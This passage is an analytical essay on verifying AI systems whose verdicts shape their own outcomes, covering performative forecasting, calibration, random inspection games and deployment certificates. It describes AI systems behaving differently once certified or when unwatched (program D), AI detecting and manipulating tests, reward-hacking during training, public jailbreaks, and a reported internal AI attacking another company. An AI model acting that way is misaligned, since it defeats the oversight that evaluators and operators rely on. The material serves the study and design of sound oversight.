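Who leads also depends on speed. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, point out that if one side updates much faster than the other, it can settle on its best reply before the slower side moves again. The slower side is then the leader, whoever started. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write emails that get past it. If the company retrains the filter every few hours and the spammers adapt once a week, the spammers have to choose emails that will do well against a filter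 that has already adjusted to them. Zrnic and colleagues proved that the two sides settle into the equilibrium in which the slower side leads, provided the gap in speed is large enough and both learn in fairly standard ways. In one common setting, both sides did better when the people being classified led and the institution classifying them followed.

If a verdict stands for a year while the developer updates the system every week, the verifier is therefore the leader, even if the developer froze the weights on the day of the inspection. When one side gains exactly what the other loses, as with the box and its predictor, following is never worse than leading. A verifier facing a system that might work against it should therefore recheck the system at least as often as it changes.

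### Frozen policies that still react

A frozen policy can still make a system's actions depend on the verdict. Program D's code never changes, but D still misbehaves if the verifier certifies it. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (2020) defines leaders and followers by what each can observe, without reference to a clock. By that definition, D is a follower because it acts on the verdict, even if its developer wrote it years before the verifier existed.

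So frozen weights are useful only if the system has no way to read, compute or infer the verdict, or if the verifier checks the policy under both verdicts, as it could with the delivery robot. Freezing does ensure that the policy the verifier examined is the one that runs.

A system that keeps memory or continues learning after release can change even if its weights are frozen. For example, an agent might save notes in a file and read them at the start of each session. If a customer mentions in an email that the agent passed its safety inspection, and the agent records this, it will run from then on with an input that it may not have had when the verifier examined it. Since a policy takes in the whole history of observations, a verifier can in principle treat the weights, the notes and the method of updating them as one fixed policy. But it then has to show that the system is safe with every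 set of notes it might acquire, including ones that mention the verdict.

Even if each version of a system is frozen before its verdict, the developer can react to the verdict by changing the next version. Suppose a verifier relies on tests and wrongly certifies one unsafe system in a hundred. A developer whose system fails can alter it slightly and submit it again. After 50 unsafe versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, assuming that the errors are independent. To prevent this, the developer would have to commit to a number of attempts, or the verifier would have to count them and become stricter each time.

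Fixing the policy first also makes the developer the leader, who can plan for the verifier's reply. In an example that Zrnic and colleagues cite, ride-sharing drivers have logged off together to create a shortage, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then logged back on. Similarly, a developer who knows the verifier's method can choose a policy that passes without being safe. Only a sound verifier prevents this. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, Anthropic expects to keep making a strong case that its systems won't carry out catastrophic sabotage, but says it can't guarantee this because AI may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing".

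### When the operator's promise is not credible

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) made economists take commitment seriously by showing that the best plan made in advance may no longer be the best choice when the time comes. In a standard illustration, a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain announces that it won't help flood victims. The announcement would work if people believed it, but they build there anyway because they expect the government will prefer to help after a flood.

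An operator faces the same temptation. Earlier, a working system was worth 1 to him, or 0.9 if he had paid for safeguards, so he wanted them. Suppose they cost more, and a working system with safeguards is worth only 0.75. He then expects 0.98 × 0.75 = 0.735 with them and 0.80 without. He might still promise to use them to get a licence, but once he has it, he gains 0.065 by breaking the promise. An evaluator who knows this should forecast a 0.20 chance of failure, whatever he has promised. The promise is credible only if breaking it carries a penalty of more than 0.065, or more than 0.13 if he has only a 50% chance of being caught.

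The operator doesn't have to commit to a single action. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) studies leaders who can rule out only some of their possible actions, and finds that the form of a commitment matters more than the amount. Suppose the operator can scrap an uncertified system, run it with safeguards or run it without them. If he rules out running it without safeguards, its failure probability is at most 0.02, which is the probability with safeguards, since a scrapped system can't fail. If he rules out scrapping it instead, he also gives up one action in three, but he may still run the system without safeguards, and then it fails with probability 0.20.

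In 2023 Anthropic made the best-known commitment by an AI company to act on its own evaluations. If a model passed a set level of capability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy included a commitment to pause, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* in February 2026 that the company had dropped it. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed one. Governments had moved slowly, and one company alone might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards.

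The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the recommendations. It has also made some commitments that apply only if competitors do the same. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

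The record is mixed. Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards for its more capable models in May 2025, and says the policy made it develop them. It kept the commitment when that was reasonably easy, and revised it before reaching the levels where it expected compliance to be much harder. This is what one would expect from Kydland and Prescott's argument when the promiser can rewrite the promise. A verifier that treated the pause as a fixed response would have had the wrong response function from February 2026 on. If a promise depends on competitors, the verifier also has to consider what they will do. Outside checks make revision harder, and Anthropic has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But requesting a review doesn't let the Trust stop the company from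 changing the policy.

### Forecasting each case separately

The release example has no correct single forecast because the operator uses one number to answer two questions. He wants to know how risky the system is without safeguards to decide whether to add them. The evaluator is forecasting how often the system will actually fail, which depends on the operator's decision. A conditional forecast gives a separate probability of failure for each case, 0.20 without safeguards and 0.02 with them. Both probabilities stay correct whatever the operator decides.

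If the operator applies his threshold of 0.10 to the failure rate forecast without safeguards, he adds them. Anyone who knows his rule can then work out that the system will fail with probability 0.02, and announcing this number doesn't change it, because he no longer bases his decision on it. The rule also works for the system with failure rates of 0.05 without safeguards and 0.005 with them. He leaves the safeguards out, and it fails with probability 0.05. Getting a single correct number takes both a conditional forecast and an operator who has committed to a rule.

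Climate scientists already forecast each case separately. Boeken and colleagues cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts temperatures for several scenarios of air pollution. Governments can cut emissions in response without making any of those forecasts false. In the paper's pandemic example, where any forecast of a single outcome was wrong, the correct conditional forecast is many infections without social distancing and few with it.

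Their theorem states when this is guaranteed to work. Let F be the forecast, A the response on which the forecaster conditions, and Y the outcome. A causal diagram shows which of these can influence which, directly or through other variables. The theorem assumes that no hidden factor affects both A and Y, and that A has a limited list of possible values. For any such diagram, the following are equivalent:

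- Every system that fits the diagram has a conditional forecast that is correct for each response that can occur.
- Every such system has a conditional forecast that is correct for all responses, including those that never occur.
- In every such system, the probability of Y given A doesn't depend on F.
- A separates F from Y in the diagram, meaning that the forecast can affect the outcome only through the response.

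For one direction of the proof, suppose the forecast F affects the outcome Y only through the response A. The probability of Y given A is then the same whatever anyone announces, so the forecaster can announce it. For the other direction, suppose some path from F to Y bypasses A. Boeken and colleagues place a contrapredictive device, like Ismael's box, on that path. The device uses two different distributions of outcomes, P and Q. It produces P if the forecast names Q for any response, and Q otherwise. No conditional forecast is correct for this device, because conditioning on A doesn't block the path it acts on.

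The theorem is about guarantees for a whole class of systems. A particular system may have a correct forecast even without conditioning, as with the operator who added safeguards in proportion to the risk.

An AI system that learns its own verdict creates the kind of path that the theorem rules out. Suppose a system with safeguards fails with probability 0.02 if it doesn't know the verdict, but 0.30 if it knows that it was certified. The evaluator's forecast of 0.02 is then wrong whenever the verdict leaks. She can forecast separately for systems that know the verdict and systems that don't. But each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of forecasts, so ten conditions require 1,024 forecasts, each with its own evidence. Cutting off the system's access to the verdict is usually easier, and it leaves the operator's response as the only path. Conditional forecasts therefore rely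 on the developer's commitment to keep the verdict from the system, as well as on the operator's commitment.

The assumption about hidden factors also matters. Suppose half of a company's systems are sturdy, failing with probability 0.10 without safeguards and 0.01 with them, and half are shaky, failing with probability 0.30 and 0.03. The averages are 0.20 and 0.02, as in the release example. If the operator treats all systems alike, the evaluator's conditional forecast is right. But if his engineers can identify the shaky systems and he adds safeguards only to those, then 3% of the systems with safeguards fail and 10% of those without. Both of her numbers are then wrong, even though they correctly describe the average effect of safeguards. To forecast correctly, she would need to know what the engineers know. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard in practice to justify assuming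 that the outcome depends on the forecast only through the response.

Forecasters can sometimes avoid this problem by predicting only the near future. Boeken and colleagues cite a study of COVID-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that looked only a short time ahead, so that changes in public health measures would have little effect on the numbers. The outcome was largely settled before anyone could react to the forecast. An evaluator could likewise forecast only a system's first day of use, but this wouldn't help an operator who needs to know about the following year.

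### Responses that nobody chooses

After the operator adds safeguards, he can check the forecast of 0.02 but not the forecast of 0.20, just as nobody could check the false forecast for Route A. Boeken and colleagues therefore call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right about every response that can occur, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the responses that can't. Their impossibility theorem showed that the usual scoring rules can fail to reward either kind of correctness.

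Experience also corrects forecasts that are too optimistic about an option but not those that are too pessimistic, because a pessimistic forecast can keep the option from being tried. Suppose a working system is worth 1, or 0.9 with safeguards, and the operator adds safeguards if the forecast risk of failure without them is above 0.118. If the evaluator understates that risk as 0.10, he leaves them out, 20% of the systems fail, and everybody sees her mistake. If she exaggerates it as 0.60, he adds them and nobody sees how often the systems would have failed without them. Her exaggeration can still do harm, since the same figure might lead an operator with more expensive safeguards to add them when he would have been better off without them.

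Boeken and colleagues proved that the problem disappears if every response has some chance of occurring, whatever the forecast, and the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. With enough data, a forecaster who fits her conditional forecast to the outcomes then gets it right after one round of retraining, and further rounds don't change it. Her batch forecasts alternated forever between 0.20 and 0.02 when she announced one number, but they would settle after one round if she announced both, 0.20 without safeguards and 0.02 with them. However, the operator would have to run some systems without safeguards even after she told him that one in five of those would fail.

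## Randomizing forecasts and inspections

Conditional forecasts need an operator who will read two numbers and stick to a rule. If an evaluator may publish only one number, and the operator reacts to it using a threshold, she can't make any single forecast correct, but her forecasts might still be calibrated over many systems. For example, if she rates hundreds of systems at 10% and one in ten of them fails, her forecasts are calibrated, whatever each system's probability of failure was. Whether she can guarantee calibration against a subject that reacts to her forecasts depends largely on whether she may randomize them.

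### An opponent who sees the forecast

In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid proved that a forecaster with consistent beliefs must be certain that her own forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. He wondered whether any such forecaster would be calibrated whatever happened, and Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none would. In Oakes's example, the weather reacts to the forecast. If the forecaster announces a chance of rain x, it rains with probability x + 1/2 when x is at most one-half, and with probability 1 − x otherwise. A forecast of 30% brings rain on 80% of days, and a forecast of 80% brings it on 20%. Since this response function has no fixed point, the frequency of rain never matches the forecast.

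In the same year, Dawid published a simpler example, which *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) discusses. It rains if the forecast probability of rain is below one-half and stays dry otherwise. Suppose the forecaster uses Laplace's rule, an old and sensible method that gives a forecast of (k + 1)/(n + 1) on day n if it has rained on k days so far.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
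|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Rain | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

It rains on half the days and the forecasts approach one-half, so the average forecast nearly matches the frequency of rain. But it never rains on days when the forecaster says 0.50, and it always rains when she says less. Wet and dry days visibly alternate. If she follows this pattern and announces 0 for day 9 and 1 for day 10, it will rain on day 9 and stay dry on day 10.

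Foster and Hart (2018) write in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* that, against an opponent like this, the average gap between forecast and frequency is at least 50 percentage points whatever the forecaster does. They add that the opponent doesn't need to read the forecast if the forecaster's method involves no chance, because he can run the method himself, as program D runs its verifier.

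### Hiding the last digit

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treated forecasting as a game against nature. They proved that a forecaster who may randomize can bring her forecasts and the observed frequencies as close together as she likes, whatever nature does. Each day she works out a probability for each number she might announce, then uses those probabilities to draw one number at random. Nature chooses the weather without seeing the result of the draw.

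Dean Foster later found a much shorter method. Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, divides the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, for example of one percentage point, and uses only their midpoints as forecasts. Each day the forecaster does the following:

1. For every interval, she looks up how often it rained on the days when she announced its midpoint.
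2. If that frequency lies inside the interval for any of them, she announces that midpoint. An interval she has never used counts as correct.
3. Otherwise there are two neighbouring intervals such that it rained too often when she announced the lower one and too seldom when she announced the upper one. She picks one of the two at random, and gives each a probability proportional to the accumulated error of the other.

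Two such neighbours must exist because the frequency can't be below the lowest interval or above the highest, so the error has to change direction somewhere in between.

With the probabilities in step 3, neither rain nor dry weather helps the opponent. Suppose the lower forecast has had six rainy days too many and the upper one three too few. The forecaster announces the lower forecast with probability 1/3 and the upper with probability 2/3. If the opponent chooses rain, he has a 1/3 chance of increasing the error of six and a 2/3 chance of reducing the error of three. Weighted by the sizes of the errors, these effects cancel (6 × 1/3 = 3 × 2/3), and they also cancel if he chooses dry weather. The sum of the squared errors can then grow only by chance, by about one a day at most. After T days the accumulated error is roughly √T, so the error per day shrinks like 1/√T. Gupta and Ramdas (2022),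 in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, proved that this rate is the best possible in general.

The opponent may know the method, the whole past record and even the probabilities for today's draw. But he must not see the result of the draw before he chooses, because the error may then never shrink, as Gupta and Ramdas note. The two possible forecasts are so close that, in Foster's words, the randomization "only hides the last digit of the forecast". For example, the opponent can know that the forecast will be either 0.495 or 0.505, as long as he doesn't know which.

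That last digit has to become finer over time for the forecaster's average error to shrink to zero. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, considered a forecaster whose possible announcements are at least a fixed gap apart. The opponent makes it dry whenever she is more likely than not to announce a number above one-half, and makes it rain otherwise. However long they play, her average error on either the forecasts above one-half or the rest keeps returning to at least a quarter of the gap. With a gap of one percentage point, this minimum is a quarter of a percentage point, which hardly matters in practice.

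Unlike a weather forecaster, who can keep a digit to herself until the evening, the evaluator in the release example has to reveal her full number before the operator decides about safeguards. He therefore sees the result of the random draw before he acts, and with a threshold of 0.10 the last digit may determine his decision. Foster and Vohra's guarantee doesn't apply in this case.

### Forecasts that no smooth test can fault

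Vovk and colleagues found a guarantee that holds even when the forecasts are published, but only against a weaker kind of test. In this test, a sceptic bets at the forecaster's odds, and her forecasts are judged bad if he grows rich. If she announces p, he stakes S(p), which is positive if he bets on the event and negative if he bets against it. He then wins S(p) × (y − p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

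Suppose that he has to tell her, before she announces anything, what he would stake at each possible forecast, and that the stake has no jumps. She can then stop him from ever winning:

- If his stake is zero at some forecast, she announces that one, and no money changes hands.
- If his stake is positive everywhere, he would bet on the event at any price. She announces 1, and he can't gain.
- If his stake is negative everywhere, she announces 0, for the same reason.

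A continuous stake can't change sign without passing through zero, so these are the only cases. The subject of the forecast may read it and do whatever he likes. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025), a tutorial on such methods, explains that the predictions come "not by prognostication but by correcting past mistakes".

Vovk and colleagues built on this with an algorithm called K29. For each possible forecast, it adds up the forecaster's past errors, giving most weight to those she made at nearby forecasts. It then announces a forecast for which the total is zero. They tried it on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule. They fell fairly quickly when the zeros began, and paused around one-half as they rose during the ones.

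Against Dawid's opponent, the forecasts approach one-half. Foster and Hart give a cruder version, in which the forecaster says 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. The opponent makes odd days dry and even days wet, so it rains on half of all days, and every forecast is close to 50%. They call this property smooth calibration, which means that days with nearly equal forecasts are pooled before being compared with the outcomes. This standard is lenient. In their example, it rains on only 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%, but the forecaster passes because it rains on 90 of the 300 days overall, or 30%.

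Foster and Hart proved that a deterministic forecasting method can guarantee smooth calibration against every opponent, even one who sees each forecast in advance. If the subject reacts by a fixed rule without jumps, most of the forecasts must be nearly correct, so the method also finds the correct forecast that Grunberg and Modigliani had only shown to exist. If the rule has a jump, the forecasts may cluster on both sides of it, because smooth calibration treats nearby forecasts as nearly the same.

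Gupta and Ramdas relax the test differently. Their forecaster names two probabilities a small distance apart, and the judge uses whichever is closer to the outcome. The forecaster then needs no randomness, and her error falls in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T.

### Accurate forecasts for any reaction

Perdomo used these online methods to answer Morgenstern's doubts about public forecasts. His theorem covers forecasts that change outcomes but not the facts on which the forecaster bases them. For example, a doctor's prediction may change a patient's treatment, but it doesn't change the patient's age or smoking history. The theorem doesn't cover the simulated loan applicants who altered their use of credit to get a better score. Where the theorem applies, people may react to the forecast in any way, even abruptly at a threshold, and the forecaster doesn't need to know how.

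The construction has two stages:

1. The forecaster runs an online method such as K29 on n cases. In each round, the method supplies a rule that turns the facts about a case into a forecast. She announces the forecast and observes the outcome, and the method revises the rule.
2. She keeps all n rules. For each later case she picks one of them at random, with equal chances, and announces its forecast.

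This works because the online method's guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees every forecast and then picks the worst outcome, and people reacting to real forecasts can do no worse than that. Picking at random among the old rules then gives the same average error as the first n rounds, apart from sampling noise. Farina and Perdomo's mixtures of past models, described earlier, rely on the same idea.

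To measure accuracy, Perdomo fixes a collection of tests. Each test c gives a weight between −1 and 1 to every combination of facts x and forecast p. One test might look only at smokers, and another mostly at forecasts near 0.30. The forecaster passes if the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) is close to zero. For K29 and a collection of m tests that vary smoothly with the forecast, with probability at least 1 − δ none of these averages is further from zero than

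√(m/n) + 4√((ln m + ln(1/δ))/n).

With ten tests and 95% confidence, this worst-case limit is about 0.12 after 10,000 cases and 0.012 after a million, though actual errors may be much smaller. Perdomo points out that no method can improve on the 1/√n rate without further assumptions, because that limit applies even to estimating the bias of an ordinary coin, which doesn't react to forecasts. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, he also proved that a forecaster who passes suitable tests is performatively stable, meaning that no rule in the comparison group would do better on the data her forecasts produce.

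He then shows how little a perfect pass may be worth. Suppose the response function is g(p) = p + 0.01 for forecasts up to one-half and g(p) = p − 0.01 above it. No single forecast is correct, since each misses by one percentage point. Now let the forecaster toss a fair coin and announce either 0.5 or 0.5001. After the first announcement the event has probability 0.51, and after the second 0.4901. Her forecasts average 0.50005 and so do the probabilities. On a test c, her score is

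0.005 × (c(0.5) − c(0.5001)).

A test without jumps gives the two numbers almost the same weight, so the forecaster can make the score as small as she likes by moving them closer together.

Her expected squared error is about 0.25, the same as for forecasting a fair coin toss. If she had announced 0, the event would have happened once in a hundred times, and her expected squared error would have been 0.01. Announcing 1 would have done equally well. The mixture passes every continuous test but has nearly the highest error she could get. She would fail a test with a jump, because the event happens 51% of the time after a forecast of exactly 0.5. But a reviewer would need about 10,000 such cases to distinguish 51% from 50% with any confidence.

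### Mixing forecasts in the release example

The evaluator can randomize too. She announces a number just under 0.10, say 0.0999, with probability 4/9, and 0.10 with probability 5/9. Over 90 systems, she gives the lower number to about 40. The operator leaves the safeguards out of those, and 8 fail. He adds safeguards to the other 50, and one fails. In total, 9 of the 90 systems fail, which matches her forecasts when they are rounded to 10%. The evaluator who kept announcing the average of all earlier batches drifted towards this same mixture unintentionally.

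Both announcements are wrong, because the first leads to a failure rate of 0.20 and the second to 0.02. A reviewer who rounds her forecasts to the nearest percentage point will find her record perfect. One who sorts them by the fourth decimal place will see the problem after a few dozen cases, because the gap between the two failure rates is far easier to detect than Perdomo's gap of one percentage point.

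Calibration also leads to more failures. If she had always announced 0.10, the operator would have added safeguards every time and about two of the 90 systems would have failed, so she would have overstated the risk fivefold. Mixing her forecasts makes her record match the outcomes, but about seven more systems fail. I can't think of an operator who would accept those failures for the sake of calibration.

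### Random inspection

Randomizing inspections is more useful than randomizing forecasts, because random inspections change how the subject behaves, while random forecasts only make the forecaster's errors cancel out.

In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone who has an incentive to break his legal obligations is meeting them (*Recursive Inspection Games*, 2014). *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains why neither side can settle on a fixed plan. If the inspector never checks, the subject breaks the rule. The inspector then wants to check, so the subject wants to comply, and the inspector would then rather not spend resources on checking. Both must therefore choose at random, and neither may see the other's choice before making his own.

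*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the rates at which this cycle comes to rest. A subject who breaks the rule makes some gain, and pays a penalty if the inspector checks him. His expected payoff is the gain minus the inspection rate times the penalty. It equals zero when

inspection rate = gain / penalty.

He breaks the rule if inspections are rarer than this and complies if they are more frequent.

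Random inspections can make the operator with the expensive safeguards keep his promise to use them. Breaking it gained him 0.065. Suppose he loses his licence, a loss of 1, if an inspector finds the safeguards missing. Inspecting more than 6.5% of releases is then enough to deter him. If the inspector secretly draws 7 in every 100 releases at random, the operator's average loss from leaving out the safeguards is 0.07, which exceeds his gain of 0.065. He therefore keeps his promise, each system fails with probability 0.02, and the evaluator can correctly announce 0.02.

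Inspecting is worthwhile only if the share of violators times the reward for catching one exceeds the cost of a check, so in equilibrium the subject breaks the rule at a rate equal to cost / reward. If a check costs 0.01 and the reward for a catch is 0.10, the operator omits the safeguards from 10% of releases, and the overall failure rate is 0.038. Each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs, so doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate, to 3.25%, and leaves the violation rate at 10%.

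An inspector who can commit to a plan in advance avoids this. *Recursive Inspection Games* attributes the idea of inspector leadership to Michael Maschler, and finds that if the inspector commits to his random plan, the subject obeys the rule as long as inspections remain. The inspector therefore has to keep checking 7% of releases even though he never finds anything, which will look wasteful to whoever pays him. But if he has only one inspection for 14 releases and uses it on the third, the operator can safely skip the safeguards on the remaining eleven. A separate random draw for each release avoids this, though the inspector then can't know in advance how many checks he will have to pay for.

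Developers can apply the same ratio to an AI system in training. If cheating on a task earns the system one extra point of reward and each detected cheat loses it 50, then cheating lowers its average reward when developers check more than 2% of tasks. This assumes that the system can't tell which tasks will be checked. Checking also doesn't deter a policy like program D's, which faces no penalty once training is over.

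### Why neither method settles a single case

The single outcome a company sees after a release can't refute a forecast strictly between 0 and 1. Even over a long series, calibration doesn't show that the forecaster knew anything about the individual cases. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two perfectly calibrated forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts a 100% and a 0% chance of rain on alternate days and is always right, while the other forecasts 50% every day.

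*Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) points out that, by Foster and Vohra's theorem, a meteorologist who knows nothing about the weather can imitate an expert who does. In its simplest form, the K29 algorithm uses only its own past forecasts and their outcomes. An evaluator could use it to build an excellent record without ever examining a system, so that record would be no reason to trust her forecast for the next one.

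Random inspection examines the systems themselves, but only some of them. If a fifth of 100 releases lack their safeguards and the inspector checks seven at random, he has about a one-in-five chance of finding all seven in order (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). For the other 93, he relies on the operator judging that the risk of a penalty outweighs the gain from skipping the safeguards. If a competitor's launch raises that gain from 0.065 to 0.10 for one release, the 7% inspection rate no longer deters the operator, and that release still has only a 7% chance of being checked.

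## Verifiers whose verdict decides deployment

Random inspection leaves most releases to the operator's judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement, in which a verifier must approve every output of an AI system before it reaches the world. In the release example, the evaluator's forecast only influenced which safeguards the operator used. A verifier that can block a release also determines whether there will be any behaviour to compare with its verdict.

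### The deployment loop

The developer, the verifier and the operator go through the same steps for each version of a system:

1. The developer submits a policy.
2. The verifier checks the policy against a world model and a safety specification, and issues a verdict.
3. The operator reads the verdict and decides whether to release the system, to whom, and with which safeguards.
4. The decision changes the world. Users come to rely on a released system, and attackers look for its weaknesses. If the operator doesn't release it, customers may buy something else.
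5. The changed world produces new evidence, such as incident reports. A system that nobody released produces no evidence from real use.
6. The developer revises the policy in the light of the evidence, the verifier's designers correct the world model, and the next version goes back to step 1.

The loop resembles repeated retraining in performative prediction, but here the system is revised along with the forecast about it. In credit scoring, by contrast, a bank can retrain its model but can't redesign its applicants.

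### What a certificate has to mean

Verifiers examine a system before its release, often under conditions that end with the release. Suppose the verifier in the release example studies the system during a trial with the safeguards switched on. It finds a failure probability of 0.02, below the tolerance of 0.10, and certifies the system. The operator then decides the safeguards are unnecessary and switches them off, which raises the failure probability to 0.20. The verifier's figure was correct only for the trial. A certificate is therefore useful only if it means that the system meets its specification under the conditions that follow certification.

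The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funding body, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme on such certificates. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a certificate as an easily checked argument that a controller "composed with a world model" satisfies its specification. The proof covers the controller and the world model together, so it does not carry over if the operator puts the same controller into a world with fewer safeguards.

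To see how much the verifier has to check, let *a* be the probability of failure after a pass, *b* the probability after a refusal, and *c* the tolerance.

1. If the verifier certifies the system, the operator runs it under whatever conditions a pass leads to. The certificate is true if *a* is below *c*.
2. If the verifier refuses and nobody runs the system, it can't fail, so *b* is zero.
3. "Not certified" means only that the verifier hasn't shown *a* to be below *c*. Nothing that happens after a refusal can contradict that.
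4. The verifier therefore avoids every false verdict by certifying only systems for which it has shown that *a* is below *c*. It never has to work out *b*, or to predict which verdict it will issue.

This pass-branch condition removes the circularity. The verifier evaluates what would happen if it issued a pass, and refuses if the result is unacceptable. Program D, which misbehaves only if the verifier certifies it, fails this check like any other unsafe policy. The condition also resolves the release example, where the verifier refuses with *a* at 0.20 and *c* at 0.10.

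If people read a refusal as a forecast that the system will fail, which step 3 does not allow, then every refusal is a self-defeating forecast, because the refused system never runs and so cannot fail.

The condition protects people from false certificates, but a verifier that refuses every system also meets it. A verifier can be more useful if its certificates name the conditions they cover, such as "certified for use with the safeguards on". In the release example, the failure probability with the safeguards on is 0.02, so the verifier can pass the system. If the operator later switches the safeguards off, the certificate no longer applies, and nobody can blame the verifier for the result.

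### When a refused system keeps running

Step 2 relied on the assumption that nobody runs a system that has been refused deployment. But a developer may keep running one to test it, help its own engineers or train a successor. A system can also do harm outside the company before release. Blaze Media's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026) reports that an internal AI at OpenAI had attacked another company earlier in the year.

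If refused systems still run, *b* is no longer zero, and the verifier has to check the risk after a refusal as well as after a pass. Suppose the developer's engineers run the refused system without safeguards because they regard it as a prototype. It fails with probability 0.20 after either verdict, so neither verdict keeps the risk below 0.10. The verifier needs a third verdict that actually stops the system, or it has to treat internal use as a second deployment with its own world model and certificate.

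Refusing a system can be more dangerous than passing it. Suppose a company puts full safeguards around its public product and none around its prototypes, so that a system fails with probability 0.02 if the verifier passes it and 0.20 if the verifier refuses it. Refusing as a precaution, perhaps because the verifier ran out of time before finding a proof, then makes failure ten times as likely.

People may also replace the refused system with something worse. ARIA originally planned to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than giving customers a general-purpose chatbot. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that rapid progress has since disproved the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. A customer whose system is refused can now use a powerful one that no verifier has examined. The refused policy breaks no rule because it isn't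 running, but the customer's project may do the same damage.

Some specifications require the verifier to study the world without the system in any case. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, gives the example of a limit on the probability of harm relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual". Suppose a specification allows an AI controller for a power grid to add at most 0.01 to the yearly probability of a blackout. The verifier correctly finds that the probability with the controller would be 0.03 and believes the present probability is 0.025, so it passes the controller. If the present probability is really 0.005, the controller adds 0.025 and the certificate is false, even though the verifier correctly predicted what a pass would lead to.

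### Passes that change the release

A pass often leads the operator to use a system more widely than the verifier assumed. Suppose a system causes harm in one session in a million, and the world model describes a pilot of 10,000 sessions. The chance of any harm during the pilot is about 1%. Because the system was certified, the company opens it to the public, who use it for two million sessions in the first month. The chance of at least one harm in that month is about 86%, although the rate per session hasn't changed.

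The rate per session may well change too, because the public includes people who try to break the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of release.

A sound proof gives no protection against this unless the world model covers what people do after a pass. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a cautious approach in which the world model lists the things a person might do, rather than predicting which one they will do, and the verifier has to prove that the specification holds for all of them. The verifier could treat the operator the same way, allowing for every set of safeguards he might choose and every number of users he might admit. No choice on the list could then falsify the certificate, but fewer systems would pass. If the list for the release example includes running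 the system without safeguards, the verifier has to refuse to certify it.

They also recommend monitoring the system while it runs, to check whether the assumptions in the world model still hold, with a backup that takes over if they don't. The backup is necessary because one can't just switch off the controller of a moving car. A monitor would quickly detect missing safeguards or a million unexpected users, but it would have more trouble detecting a gradual change, such as users who stop checking the system's answers because it has passed an inspection.

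A third measure is to certify a system for a limited time, after which it must pass again or shut down, so that the verifier has less of the future to predict. With the earlier modelling error of 0.001 per step, a proved guarantee holds with probability 99% over ten steps, compared with about 90% over 100. But ten consecutive ten-step certificates together give the same 90%, unless someone corrects the world model between certifications by comparing it with what people have actually done.

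### Refusals that nobody tests

If a verifier wrongly certifies a system, people find out when it fails in use, but if the verifier wrongly refuses to certify one, there is no deployment data to reveal the mistake. Similarly, the operator who added safeguards because of an exaggerated forecast never saw how the system would have done without them.

Suppose a verifier's world model doubles the risk of every system that can browse the web, and that all such systems actually fail with probability 0.06. The verifier calculates 0.12, refuses them all, and never receives the data that would correct it. Suppose the model also halves the risk of systems that handle payments, which actually fail with probability 0.18. The verifier calculates 0.09 and certifies them, and after a few dozen releases the mistake is obvious. Over many rounds, the verifier corrects the errors that let unsafe systems through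 but not those that keep safe ones out, so its record on certified systems shows only improvement.

A sound proof doesn't help, because soundness restricts only what a verifier certifies, not what it refuses.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes the same difficulty on a small scale. A warehouse robot trains in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut it has hardly ever used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified. But if the robot then keeps away, it collects no data about the shortcut, and the route stays uncertified whether or not the forklifts are a real danger.

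Delgrange proposes verifying a policy continually while the robot learns, instead of only after training. When the safety margin becomes too small, the verifier would send the robot to collect data where its model is least reliable. This would end the deadlock, provided the data come from the right conditions. If the warehouse sends the robot down the shortcut at night to avoid accidents, the robot will meet no forklifts and wrongly learn that the shortcut is safe. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work on a large scale.

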